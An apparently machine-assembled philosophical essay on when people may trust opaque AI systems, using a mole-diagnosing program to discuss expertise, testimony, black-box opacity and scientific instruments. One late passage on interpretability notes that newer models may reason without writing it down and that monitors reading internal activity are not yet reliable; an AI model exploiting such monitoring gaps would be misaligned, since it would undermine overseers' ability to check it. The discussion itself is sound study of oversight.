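# Trusting opaque computers as experts: black boxes, instruments and the human standard

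## Experts, instruments and trust

People now ask computer systems many questions that they used to ask doctors, lawyers and other experts. Often nobody, not even the people who built the system, can follow how it arrives at its answer. Philosophers have long asked when a person is justified in believing something because someone else told her. Computer systems raise this question in an unusual form, because it is unclear whether a computer's output counts as telling someone something.

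Suppose a family doctor photographs a mole on a patient's back and sends the picture to a diagnostic program, which returns "melanoma, 83%". The mole looks harmless to the doctor. Neither she nor the company that sells the program can tell which features of the picture produced the result. She will order a biopsy if she believes it and send the patient home if she doesn't.

A doctor can't simply assume that she knows better than an AI model. According to the Ann Arbor Independent's article *Dr. ChatGPT is getting good at diagnosing*, an April 2026 study found that OpenAI's o1, by then an old model, outperformed experienced doctors at diagnosing actual emergency room patients. A written explanation might not help her either. Medical models often write out their reasoning in plain language, though Massachusetts General Hospital's *The AI Black Box* (2025) warns that this may not last. But an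 explanation can also persuade people of a wrong answer. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Medicine*, with primary care physicians and laypeople, in which adding explanations to an AI recommendation did more harm than good in some situations.

### How a learned system gets its behaviour

Programmers can write a diagnostic program as a set of rules, such as "if the border of the mole is irregular, add two points". The builders of a learned system instead set up a neural network, in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. They also collect examples, say 100,000 photographs of moles, each labelled "cancer" or "not cancer". The parameters start out random, so the network's first answers are useless. A training procedure compares those answers with the labels, works out for each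 parameter whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, and shifts the parameter a little in that direction. It repeats this with many batches of pictures. When the answers match the labels well enough, the builders test the network on pictures it has not processed before.

The builders wrote the training procedure, chose the examples and decided what counts as an error, but they did not write the rule that gives this mole 83%. Any such rule is spread across the network's parameters. *Is opaque reasoning justifiable in healthcare* (2025) points out that deep networks have billions of parameters, which interact in ways that people cannot follow in real time. The network may also have learned an unintended cue. If the doctors who took the training pictures tended to lay a ruler beside the moles that worried them, a ruler in the picture may raise the score.

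Chatbots also get their behaviour from examples. Developers first train a network to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, then train it further on a small, chosen set of example dialogues. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced the origin of chatbots' stock reply that they are not conscious. The reply hardly appears in the original text but is common in the example dialogues, and training on those dialogues made it the default.

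### Experts and epistemic authorities

The patient believes the doctor because he takes her for an expert. Many later writers start from the definition of an expert that the philosopher Alvin Goldman gave in *Experts* (2001). On his definition, an expert in a field has far more true beliefs about it than most people do, and also the skill to use them to answer new questions. Goldman adds that an expert must know a lot about the field, not just more than other people. If nearly everyone is badly wrong about something and Jones avoids a few of the common mistakes, Jones is still not an expert. A reputation for expertise is also different from expertise itself. *Expertise Explained* (2025) observes that patients go by the white coat and the stethoscope, which are only signs of expertise.

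An expert knows or can do far more in a field than most people and can use this to answer new questions in it. Philosophers disagree about what this knowledge must include. In *On What It Takes to Be an Expert*, Croce imagines a ski instructor who memorizes 10,000 physiology exam questions and their correct answers. He now has more true beliefs about physiology than almost anyone, but he is obviously not an expert. Croce concludes that an expert must understand how the parts of the field relate to each other. Grundmann, in a chapter called *Experts*, thinks this requirement is too strict. The Indian mathematician Ramanujan reached correct solutions to hard problems without having proofs, and it would be strange to deny that he was an expert. For Grundmann, an expert needs more evidence than most people have, more skill in reasoning from it, and enough competence as a result.

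An epistemic authority is a source so much better placed than you on a subject that you have special reason to believe what it says. Authority is a relation between two parties, whereas an expert has to meet a standard that doesn't depend on who is asking. Croce gives the example of a grandmother who remembers a little zoology and explains to her grandson how fish breathe. She is an authority for him but not an expert. He also describes a brilliant chemist, an expert who makes discoveries but is no authority for laypeople because she has no ability to deal with their questions.

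*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) uses the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition of an authority as someone "able, and prepared" to help another person reach her goal, such as a true belief about a mole. The word "prepared" seems to apply to people rather than programs. Lange notes that some accounts require an authority to have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons, while others require only a superior position. A diagnostic program is much more likely to qualify under the looser accounts.

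### How a novice can choose between experts

If the patient asks a second doctor, who contradicts the first, she faces what Goldman calls the novice/2-expert problem. She has to decide which of two supposed experts to believe, but she has no opinions about the field, or none she trusts enough to use as a check. Plato asked whether someone who is not a doctor can tell a real one from a pretender. The philosopher John Hardwig held that a layperson's reliance on experts is necessarily blind. Goldman thinks that goes too far. The novice lacks the expert's reasons, but she may have reasons of her own to think they are good. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that could give her such reasons.

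A layperson can listen to the arguments of two experts who disagree. She won't be able to assess most of the premises, but she can notice if one expert answers every objection while the other never offers a rebuttal. Goldman takes this as a sign of greater knowledge, but an unreliable one, because a well-coached witness also sounds fluent. Grundmann gives it almost no weight because a quack may do just as well or better. Sometimes the layperson has no arguments to listen to. Boyd (2023), in *Black-Box Expertise and AI Discourse*, complains that a McKinsey forecast of AI's economic value cited a "proprietary database" and more than 100 experts without naming any of them.

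She can count how many other experts agree with each side. Here Goldman has a piece of mathematics that is worth going through. Suppose an expert X would assert a hypothesis H with probability 0.8 if H were true and 0.2 if it were false. By Bayes' rule, X's word multiplies the novice's odds on H by 0.8/0.2, that is, by 4. Even odds become 4 to 1. If an equally good expert Y, who worked independently, also asserts H, the odds go up fourfold again, to 16 to 1. But if Y repeats whatever X believes, then Y would have agreed with X whether H was true or not. The extra factor is 1/1, and the odds stay at 4 to 1. In general Y's agreement adds something only if

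P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

A thousand disciples of a guru therefore count for no more than the guru. In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but he rejects the general principle and argues that its formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption.

Goldman regards appraisals by third parties, such as degrees, licences and ratings, as a further form of agreement, because certifiers pass candidates who have mastered what the certifiers themselves consider fundamental. Appraisals can also become outdated, as with the renowned scientists Grundmann mentions who took up crackpot theories late in their careers.

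Signs of bias are often easier for an outsider to find. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A bias shared across a whole field is far harder to detect, and it also undermines agreement among experts as evidence.

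Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that she can check it even in a field she knows nothing about, because a question that laypeople can't answer at one time may be easy for them at another. In 2000, hardly anyone could work out whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on April 22, 2130, but on the day itself anyone there will know. If someone keeps getting such predictions right, the novice can conclude that they must have some special way of knowing, even if she has no idea what it is. She can draw the same conclusion about a mechanic whose repairs work.

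The method has limits. A juror cannot look up how often each expert witness has been right. Grundmann adds that fields such as history and philosophy make few predictions of this kind, and that scientists often confirm their predictions in laboratories, in terms laypeople can't understand. He instead advises relying on science as an institution to identify people who are at least minimally competent, and then accepting what most of them agree on.

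### Believing a person and reading an instrument

A doctor who says "this is probably cancer" is giving testimony, which means she tells another person that something is so and he can hold her responsible for it. An instrument, such as a thermometer or a blood test, is a device or procedure whose output people use as evidence without holding it responsible for the result. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) distinguishes the two by how people treat them. People check whether a thermometer is calibrated, but not whether it is honest. With a speaker, they also ask whether she is sincere and well placed to know, they challenge her, and they take it seriously when she withdraws a claim.

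Goldberg, in *Epistemic extendedness, testimony, and the epistemology of instrument-based belief*, argues that the difference between relying on a speaker and relying on an instrument matters for knowledge as well as for how we treat the source. In testimony, the process that produces the hearer's belief extends into the speaker, so assessing the belief also means assessing the speaker's part in that process. He denies that the same is true of beliefs we form by reading an instrument such as a clock.

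The diagnostic program fits neither description well, and a chatbot fits even worse, because its sentences look just like testimony. Yet philosophers usually define testimony as requiring an intention to communicate, and *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* says that present-day AI systems probably lack one. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) similarly says, about responsibility, that a language model inherits the products of human testimony from its training text without acquiring the standing of a testifier.

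A similar division separates reliance from trust. Relying on something means acting on the expectation that it will work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* follows Richard Holton in saying that you must plan on it happening, though you may have doubts. Trust in the stronger sense also involves holding an agent responsible. The philosopher Annette Baier distinguishes the two by how you may feel when things go wrong. You may feel disappointed when an alarm clock breaks, but you can feel betrayed only by someone you trusted. *Can AI become an Expert?* (Kim 2024) borrows a case that shows both attitudes towards one person. Suppose you are lost on the way to a bookshop, overhear a passenger give a taxi driver the same address, and follow the taxi. You are relying on the driver. If you tell her that you'll be following and she agrees, you are trusting her.

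Philosophers disagree about what trust adds to reliance, with some proposing goodwill, others self-interest and others moral commitment. On Baier's view, a patient whose melanoma went undetected could feel betrayed by the doctor but only disappointed by the program. Some writers on AI want more than competence from the machine. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), for example, also calls for "epistemically virtuous behavior" from AI agents.

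### Entitlement and justification

A detective believes that Smith is the murderer because his fingerprints are on the weapon and he had a motive. She has a justification, meaning reasons she knows of and could give if challenged. You probably have no argument for your belief that you ate breakfast this morning, and you needn't know anything about how memory works or how often it fails, but you still have a right to the belief. Philosophers call such a right an entitlement. Both examples come from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Epistemic Entitlement*.

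You can lose an entitlement. If you know that you have taken a hallucinogenic drug, you have no right to believe in the three-foot bumblebee you see in front of you. The two philosophers who did most to develop the idea in its early years disagree about where the right comes from. Fred Dretske held that it arises because a responsible person could not help forming the belief. Tyler Burge also required that the source be reliable, at least in normal circumstances, and he extended entitlement to what other people tell you. On his principle, you may accept what someone presents as true if you understand it and have no stronger reason against it. Goldman shows that little of this entitlement may remain once you know something about the speaker. In his example, you sit in a parked car with your eyes shut, believing a man nearby who calls out the make and colour of passing cars, and then open your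 eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold.

It is unclear what either view entitles the doctor to believe. She can't help believing that the screen shows 83%, but she can easily doubt that the mole is a melanoma, so Dretske's account seems to cover only her belief about the screen. Burge's principle would also entitle her to accept the diagnosis if the program *presents* its result as true in the way a colleague does, but whether it does is part of the dispute about testimony. Without an entitlement to accept the diagnosis, she needs a justification, such as the results of a trial in which the program diagnosed moles like this one.

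### Three questions about the program

In hesitating, the doctor mixes up three questions: whether anyone can know how the program works, whether its answers are reliable, and who or what decides whether an answer is correct.

A method can be easy to understand without being accurate, and the reverse is also possible. A rule that classifies every mole on the left side of the body as malignant is easy to understand but useless, while a program that nobody understands might be right nearly every time. Whether the program is right also depends on the standard used to judge it. Testers might compare its answers with the opinions of three dermatologists, a pathologist's reading of a biopsy under a microscope, or what has happened to the patients five years later. The same answers could get a different score under each standard.

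## What it means to call a system a black box

A black box is a system that people know, or choose to treat, only through its inputs and outputs. The company behind the doctor's diagnostic program could send her every number in it, and she still wouldn't know why it gave this mole 83%. The label covers several situations, some much easier to do something about than others.

### Humphreys's definition of opacity

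Philosophers usually discuss black boxes in terms that come from work on computer simulation. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if and only if there is at least one of its "epistemically relevant elements" that X doesn't know at that time. The process is *essentially* opaque to X if X cannot know all of these elements, "given the nature of X". Humphreys says that what makes an element relevant depends on the kind of process. Roughly, an element is relevant if it bears on whether the result is right.

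Suppose a girl divides 7,304 by 8 on paper. She finds that 8 goes into 73 nine times with 1 left over, into 10 once with 2 left over, and into 24 exactly three times, so the answer is 913. The division is not opaque to her because she knows every step. Her brother, who reads only the answer, knows none of the steps, so the division is opaque to him. But it is not essentially opaque to him, because he can learn the method.

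A weather simulation is different because a person could check any one of its steps but not all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* explains that scientists often calculate step by step because they cannot solve a model's equations directly. A modest forecast might divide the air into a million boxes, store six quantities for each box, such as temperature and pressure, and update them every ten minutes. Five days of weather would take 720 rounds, or about 4.3 billion updates. Someone who checked one update per second, day and night, would need about 137 years.

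Humphreys concludes that simulations like this are essentially opaque to human beings, even in groups. He calls it a fantasy to suggest that a person with enough time could do the whole calculation by hand, because a forecast that takes a million years is useless. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, accordingly takes "impossible" in the definition to mean impossible in practice, with limited time, money and computing power. Essential opacity therefore need not be permanent, and Humphreys accepts that a simulation's opacity would disappear if mathematicians found a direct solution to its equations.

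If a neural network is tiny, you can work out everything it does from a printout of its numbers. For example, a single artificial neuron might have two inputs, each either 0 or 1. It multiplies each input by 1, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total is more than 1.5. You can see that it computes "and", because both inputs have to be 1. If you lower the threshold to 0.5, it computes "or".

In a network with millions of weights, every line of the printout is just as simple, but nobody can read a rule off it. If the relevant elements are the individual multiplications and additions, the network is opaque for the same reason as the forecast, because there are too many of them to check. Someone who did manage to check them all would know that the computer had done its sums correctly, but she still might not know whether the program was reacting to the mole's border or to a ruler beside it.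 Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar point. If a computer followed every molecule in a glass of water, it would produce a mountain of computer tape, and you would have no way to recognise turbulence or temperature in it.

Zednik argues that the weights are often the wrong elements to look for. Networks can learn to represent abstract properties that don't correspond to any single weight, and different people need to know different things. In his example of a program that assesses loan applications, the bank teller has to know what to enter under "income", while the engineer who repairs the program has to know which internal variables affect the result. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, argues that Humphreys's definition is too narrow to capture everything that is opaque about simulations. The printed network gives some support to this, at least if only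 the steps of the calculation count as relevant elements.

### Secrecy, training and size

The definition can also seem too broad. Schliesser (2026) applied it to chatbots in a blog post, *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*. One reader objected that he didn't know how his refrigerator or mountain bike worked either. Schliesser replied that opacity is relative to whoever is responsible for the process. Another reader pointed out that when a bike breaks, experts can usually trace the failure to a manufacturing defect.

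It therefore matters why a system is opaque, and to whom. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, cite Jenna Burrell's three sources of opacity: secrecy, the user's lack of technical training, and the scale and complexity of the system. Their example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. Its documentation suggests that COMPAS is not especially complex, but outsiders have no access to the program.

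A company can end secrecy by showing its program to independent experts, and an untrained user can take a course or ask someone with training. Neither remedy helps much when a system is too large to understand. In *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, von Eschenbach (2021) notes that a deep network may never become transparent, even to experts. The doctor may face all three obstacles at once, and publishing the program would remove only the secrecy.

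### What the builders of a network know

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of training to focus on what even skilled builders may not know about a system. She distinguishes three kinds of transparency. *Functional* transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rules the system uses to turn inputs into outputs. *Structural* transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. *Run* transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data used.

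You can have any of these kinds of transparency without the others, and the mistakes you miss depend on which kind is lacking. Climate models contain many "kludges", quick fixes that programmers add because they make the model work rather than for any reason in climate theory. With enough kludges, nobody can say exactly which algorithm the model follows, so it loses functional transparency. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomy project, ran the same calculation on two standard software packages and discovered coding errors that their field had not known about. The errors had gone unnoticed for lack of structural transparency. In telescopes on high-altitude balloons, cosmic rays hit the electronics and change the stored data. Neither the algorithm nor the code would reveal this, so you have to know about the particular run to find it.

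On Creel's account, a neural network lacks functional transparency. Its builders know the learning algorithm, because they wrote it. At least for smaller networks, they can also trace how the numbers in an input lead to the output, so in a limited sense they have structural transparency. They can have run transparency too, if they record which photograph went into which version of the program on which machine. But they don't know the rule that the training produced, which is what the doctor wants to ask them about.

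Creel also criticises Humphreys's idea that a process would become transparent if someone slowed it down enough to examine each step. Some programs would take longer than a lifetime to check, and a person who checked every step might still not understand how the steps work together or how much each one contributes to the result.

### Choosing not to look

People sometimes treat a system as a black box even though they could look inside it. Doboszewski and Elder follow the philosopher Helen Meskhidze in distinguishing this method, black-boxing, from the opacity of an object. A scientist who uses the method deliberately ignores details that she thinks don't matter for her purpose. For example, a hospital that tests two diagnostic programs on the same 1,000 moles can ignore how they work, even if one is a short list of rules that anyone could read. Opacity and black-boxing are both different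 from cognitive impenetrability. A process is cognitively impenetrable if what its owner or user believes or wants doesn't alter how it works.

More than 11,000 volunteers searched images from the Hubble Space Telescope and found 1,488 asteroid trails. Astronomers used the volunteers' answers to train a network and ran it on the whole archive. It picked out 2,487 possible new trails, and the astronomers confirmed 1,701 of them. They learned that almost a third were unconfirmed without needing to know how the network worked internally. Doboszewski and Elder conclude that the network's opacity did not undermine judgements of its reliability. They add that if the network had made many mistakes, its opacity could have made the cause hard to find.

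Creel is less accepting of black-boxing when scientists have no other way to check the result. Humphreys had proposed that scientists stop insisting on transparency when they can't have it, and improve their models by trial and error. Creel replies that scientists can often verify a result only with another computation, so access to the process may be their best chance of noticing an error.

### Taking pictures of black holes

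Doboszewski and Elder's main case is the Event Horizon Telescope, which combines radio telescopes around the world into a virtual telescope about as wide as the Earth. Each pair of telescopes samples only a small part of the signal, so there are large gaps in the data, and many very different images would fit the data. Imaging algorithms fill the gaps by adding assumptions, for example that the image is fairly smooth and that no part of it has negative brightness.

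These assumptions could produce a picture of something that isn't there, so the astronomers use several algorithms with many different settings and compare the results. For both black holes they have imaged, the results favour a ring. The bright spots on the ring change position depending on the method, so the astronomers don't trust them.

All this takes a long time. The famous image from 2019 used data from 2017, and one published in 2025 used data from 2021. Neural networks could do the work much faster, though by mid-2026 the collaboration had not used machine learning in its official images. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers could trust an opaque network without opening it if they met certain conditions:

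- The training examples cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
- The astronomers keep track of biases that their own choices may introduce.
- They test the network on objects they have already studied by other means.
- If they go beyond what they have already studied, for example to sharper images, the network's results agree with those of independent methods.

A cosmology study shows why the condition about training examples matters. Its network estimated how much matter the universe contains, to within about 10%, from a single simulated galaxy. The network failed on galaxies from a different simulation program, and its opacity made it hard to find out why.

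Doboszewski and Elder worry most about the opacity of astronomers' simulations of the hot gas around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. This opacity doesn't come from machine learning. Astronomers compare the simulations with eleven facts drawn from observations, and none gets all eleven right. Six seemed to pass at first, but each failed at least one test when the astronomers ran them for longer. The astronomers can't tell whether the physics is incomplete, one of the measurements is wrong, or the computer's approximations are too rough. Doboszewski and Elder think this is a black box that astronomers do need to open.

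Faults in such simulations can carry over to a method that learns from them. The PRIMO algorithm learned from 30,720 simulated snapshots how fine detail goes together with the coarser structure the telescope can observe. It then doubled the sharpness of the picture of the black hole in the galaxy M87. PRIMO does not use a deep neural network, and its method is fairly easy to follow. Doboszewski and Elder still advise against drawing conclusions from the extra detail, because no independent method can confirm it yet.

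They think that if astronomers can establish that an opaque method is reliable for something as remote as a black hole, researchers in other fields should often be able to do the same for things that are easier to observe. This inference seems hasty, because astronomers already have slower methods that do the same job as the network, and a wrong picture is unlikely to hurt anyone. The doctor's independent method is a biopsy, and the program saves her nothing if she has to order one for every mole.

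### The picture that both sides share

People who disagree about trusting AI often describe it the same way, as a system with inputs, outputs and hidden inner workings. Von Eschenbach describes deep learning this way, and so do many who think its opacity is tolerable. *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (Schliesser, 2026) points out that human minds are often opaque to each other in Humphreys's sense, and that physicists have long used simulations they could not follow. Proponents of trusting AI infer that people can trust an opaque machine as they trust an opaque expert. Schliesser is more cautious, and expects AI to make skilled human checkers more valuable.

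Von Eschenbach draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks you should trust someone to do something only if you have good reason to believe she is competent and would act on your behalf. The second condition requires some insight into how and why she acts. He imagines a client who cares about the climate and whose broker knowingly invests his money in coal. The client can feel betrayed even if he makes a good profit.

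Von Eschenbach's example is Deep Patient, a network that researchers trained on the medical records of 700,000 patients. It predicted diseases such as diabetes and schizophrenia better than simpler algorithms did, but the researchers did not know how. Von Eschenbach accepts that such a system can be more reliable than human judgement, but he thinks trusting it would not be fitting, because there is no evidence that it works in a way consistent with our interests.

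This conclusion concerns trust in the strong sense and leaves open whether the doctor may rely on the program. The broker example also suggests that von Eschenbach's conditions can be met without looking inside. The client cannot observe his broker's thinking, but he can read her account statements, ask her what she has bought, and find out which rules she must follow. If evidence like this is enough for trust in a broker, a machine's hidden workings cannot be the whole reason for distrusting it.

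### What the picture leaves out

You can have plenty of evidence about a program beyond its inputs and outputs without having a full account of its workings. Some of this evidence concerns the training data. Creel discusses programs that give courts a "risk score" based partly on a person's earlier arrests. If the police are more likely to arrest members of one racial group for the same crimes, the scores will be biased too. You could study the algorithm and code for years without noticing this, but you might see it quickly if you knew how the data was collected.

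The doctor can also ask how the company tested its program, and on whom. But an operations researcher who commented on Schliesser's post about chatbots pointed out that AI companies can change the training or the surrounding software without warning users, and that the results may change significantly. Earlier test results may then no longer apply to the current program.

The people who build a program can also answer for the choices they made in training it. Von Eschenbach ends up close to this point when he recommends making the whole system of people and technology around AI more trustworthy, instead of considering the machine alone.

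What happens between a system's input and output is rarely completely hidden. R2D2, a method for making images from radio telescope data, uses a series of networks, each of which improves the previous one's picture. Each network is opaque, but astronomers can look at the picture after every stage. LIME, a technique for explaining a single decision by an opaque program, fits a simple formula to how the program behaves in similar cases. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects that such explanations give only one way the program *might* work.

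Interpretability researchers try to find out how trained networks work. They have made progress, but most of a large model remains unexplained. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states on its *Transformer Circuits Thread* that nobody really knows how large language models work internally. *The Story So Far*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes several disappointments. Different teams mapped the same model and got different results. A feature that researchers thought stood for "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God.

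Two leading teams have since changed their goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, December 2025) announced that their Google DeepMind team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving specific safety problems. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic, from fully explaining networks towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Lindsey worries that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only their outputs and written reasoning may miss problems.

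Methods that give a partial view of a model's workings are doing better. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present an improved "lens", a tool that reads out the concepts a language model represents partway through its calculation. They describe the work as preliminary, but the new lens finds the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions. Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that turn internal activity into text, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

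A method that explains only part of a system can still help someone make a decision. Suppose a tool showed only that the diagnostic program's score goes up when the picture includes a ruler. Nearly everything about the network would remain unexplained, but the doctor would have a good reason to remove the ruler and photograph the mole again.

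## Whether instruments become cognitively impenetrable to their users

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines have the same length, but one has ordinary arrowheads on both ends and the other has reversed arrowheads. The line with reversed arrowheads looks longer, even to someone who has measured both and knows they are equal. The illusion is the standard example of cognitive impenetrability, because knowing that the lines are equal doesn't change how they look.

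A doctor would benefit from instruments that are cognitively impenetrable in the sense that her opinions can't distort the results. But the phrase can also mean that she can't understand her instruments, or that she no longer notices them.

### An idea about vision

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that the mind contains modules, specialised systems that work quickly and automatically on one kind of input. Vision is his main example. The image on the retina is flat, so the visual system has to work out the depth of the scene. Some psychologists concluded that seeing is like reasoning and draws on everything a person believes. Fodor agreed that seeing is like reasoning, but thought it uses only its own small store of information. He called such a system informationally encapsulated. Müller (2005), in *There must be encapsulated nonconceptual content in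 vision*, supports Fodor by arguing that people could not have visual experiences without a module that turns raw sensation into the perception of objects.

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn defended the impenetrability of vision in a well-known 1999 paper. He took encapsulation to be the real mark of a module, and he thought it meant both that your beliefs don't influence what happens inside the module and that you have no access to what happens there. For example, you can't talk yourself out of the Müller-Lyer illusion or observe the steps that produce it.

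The vision science review *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* (2024) presents illusions as perhaps the clearest evidence for this view. According to the review, verbal instructions and emotional states have little or no effect on what people see. Psychologists still disagree about how far this holds for vision in general.

Impenetrability is useful because it lets people see things they don't expect. If you are sure there is no step in front of you, you still need to see the step if there is one. Instruments, like eyes, would be a poor check on people's expectations if they showed people only what they expected.

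### Three claims in one phrase

Writers on instruments have no settled use of the term. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, applies it to language models, which he counts as cognitively impenetrable as long as their parameters stay fixed. Other writers make related points in different words. Someone who says that an instrument is cognitively impenetrable to its users could mean any of these:

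- The user's beliefs and wishes don't change the output.
- The user can't understand the process that produces the output.
- A skilled user stops noticing the device and pays attention only to what it shows.

Only the claim about beliefs and wishes matches the Müller-Lyer case, although Pylyshyn's point about access makes it easy to confuse that claim with the one about understanding. Either can be true without the other. Anyone can understand a pair of kitchen scales, and wishing doesn't change the weight they show. The opposite case is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans stopped tapping when he noticed tiny, unintended movements by the questioner. His answers therefore depended on what the questioner believed, and nobody understood how he produced them until Pfungst investigated.

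### How a user's beliefs get into the result

A parent's conviction that her child has a fever can't raise the mercury in the thermometer. A calculator shows 913 for 7,304 divided by 8, whatever the user expected. The image in a microscope doesn't change when the biologist changes her mind, though her report of it might, because she has to decide which smudge is the nucleus.

Users' beliefs can affect results in other ways. The parent may take the temperature again if she doubts the first reading, and stop when she gets the one she expected. A scientist's beliefs influence a simulation as she builds it and chooses its equations and settings. If she looks for programming errors only when a result surprises her, she will check the results she expected less. But once the simulation is running, its output depends on the code and the data.

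The doctor's diagnostic program accepts only a photograph, so she can't enter an opinion. But if the network gives higher scores to photographs with rulers in them, and she lays a ruler beside a mole that worries her, her suspicion raises the score through the photograph. She may then take the high score as confirmation. Her beliefs have no more direct effect on the program than on the thermometer. Whether an instrument's output is independent of its user's opinions therefore also depends on how she prepares the input.

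### How people came to trust microscopes

Biologists used microscopes successfully long before anyone could properly explain how they worked. The physicist Ernst Abbe showed only in the 1870s that diffraction, the spreading of light as it passes fine structures, is essential to how the image forms. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), the philosopher Ian Hacking asked why biologists were nevertheless right to believe what they saw. He answered that they do things with a microscope as well as look through it.

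A biologist looking through a microscope can push a fine glass needle into a cell and see the needle pierce the cell wall and release its fluid. If the cell were an illusion created by the lenses, it would be hard to explain why she can act on it so dependably.

A microscope user can also compare microscopes that work in different ways. Under an electron microscope, blood platelets show small dark spots called dense bodies, and scientists wondered whether the instrument had produced them. They put the platelets on a grid with labelled squares and examined the same squares with a fluorescence microscope, which relies on different physics. The spots appeared in the same arrangement. Hacking thought it would be a preposterous coincidence if two unrelated processes had produced the same false pattern.

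The grids provide a further check. Technicians draw a large grid with letters in its squares, shrink it photographically until it is too small to see, and deposit metal on the result. Any decent microscope shows the same grid with the same letters, and the technicians know that it has this shape because they made it.

Hacking accepted that designers need optics to build a good microscope, but argued that users can be justified in trusting one without knowing optics. His methods also work on some systems that nobody understands. For example, the doctor could crop the ruler out of the photograph, or rotate the picture, and see whether the score changes. Cross-checking one network against another is less convincing than cross-checking an electron microscope against a fluorescence microscope. The two microscopes have little in common, but two networks that learned from the same photographs may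 both have learned to react to rulers.

### Physical and theoretical instruments

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, distinguishes two kinds of instrument by what justifies scientists in believing they are reliable. He counts procedures such as statistical techniques as instruments, as well as physical devices.

In a *physically mediated* instrument, a physical process connects the reading to the world. In a Geiger counter, for example, radiation enters a tube of gas with a strong electric field across it and knocks an electron loose, which knocks more electrons loose, until the pulse of charge is large enough to measure. This has to happen as long as the voltage is high enough. Users needn't know the physics. Alchemists tested acids with litmus centuries before anyone had the concept of pH, and Galileo kept improving his telescopes although the optics of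 his day couldn't explain refraction. They did need good reason to think the process was dependable, and tests to detect when it no longer was.

A *theoretically mediated* instrument carries out a procedure designed from known or hypothesised principles. Duede's main example is computer simulation. To simulate a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, a computer approximates the motion in small steps. Nobody checks every step, but scientists know what each one is for, and they can defend the result by appealing to the laws of mechanics and the mathematics of approximation. A pocket calculator is also theoretically mediated, since its user could do the sum on paper.

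Duede argues that deep learning fits neither description. A trained network isn't physically mediated, because the electrons in the computer's chips don't make its answers right. The network is a mathematical function, and a person with enough time could in principle calculate the same answers by hand. It looks more like a theoretically mediated instrument, because engineers know exactly which calculation it performs. But they don't know which general principles the calculation puts into practice, or under what conditions those principles hold. Duede still thinks scientists can be justified in relying on networks. He expects a new kind of justification, and he sees promise in techniques for observing and experimenting on the network itself.

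The argument that networks aren't physically mediated is less convincing when the input comes from a camera, because there is then an unbroken physical chain from the mole to the screen. Light from the mole hits the sensor, the sensor sets the pixel values, and the pixels determine the score. Duede accepts that many instruments mix the two kinds of process, and he would ask which one the reliability depends on "at bottom". A better version of his point may be that the doctor has causal contact with the mole but doesn't know what the score responds to. Many things in a photograph could change the score, whereas very little apart from temperature moves the mercury in a thermometer.

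His account of simulations may also be too generous. *Computer Simulations as Scientific Instruments* (Alvarado 2020) defends the view that simulations are scientific instruments, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a fairly recent alternative to treating them as models or experiments. Alvarado points out that equations change significantly when people turn them into a working program. Good reasons to believe the theory are therefore not automatically good reasons to believe the simulation. Alvarado thinks scientists need evidence about the simulation itself and can't rely on an entitlement to trust it, because otherwise their reasons might be no better than those of people who worship an oracle.

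In *Instrumental Perspectivism*, Mitchell (2019) asks whether the standards scientists use for a detection instrument can also be applied to machine learning. She compares machine learning with nuclear magnetic resonance spectroscopy, a technique for studying the structure of molecules. The comparison is more useful if you know how well people understand ordinary instruments.

### What the makers of instruments know

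David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, argued in a 2020 essay that telescopes and mathematical models once deepened people's understanding of nature, whereas neural networks often predict well in ways that people can't comprehend. This contrast overstates how well people understand older instruments.

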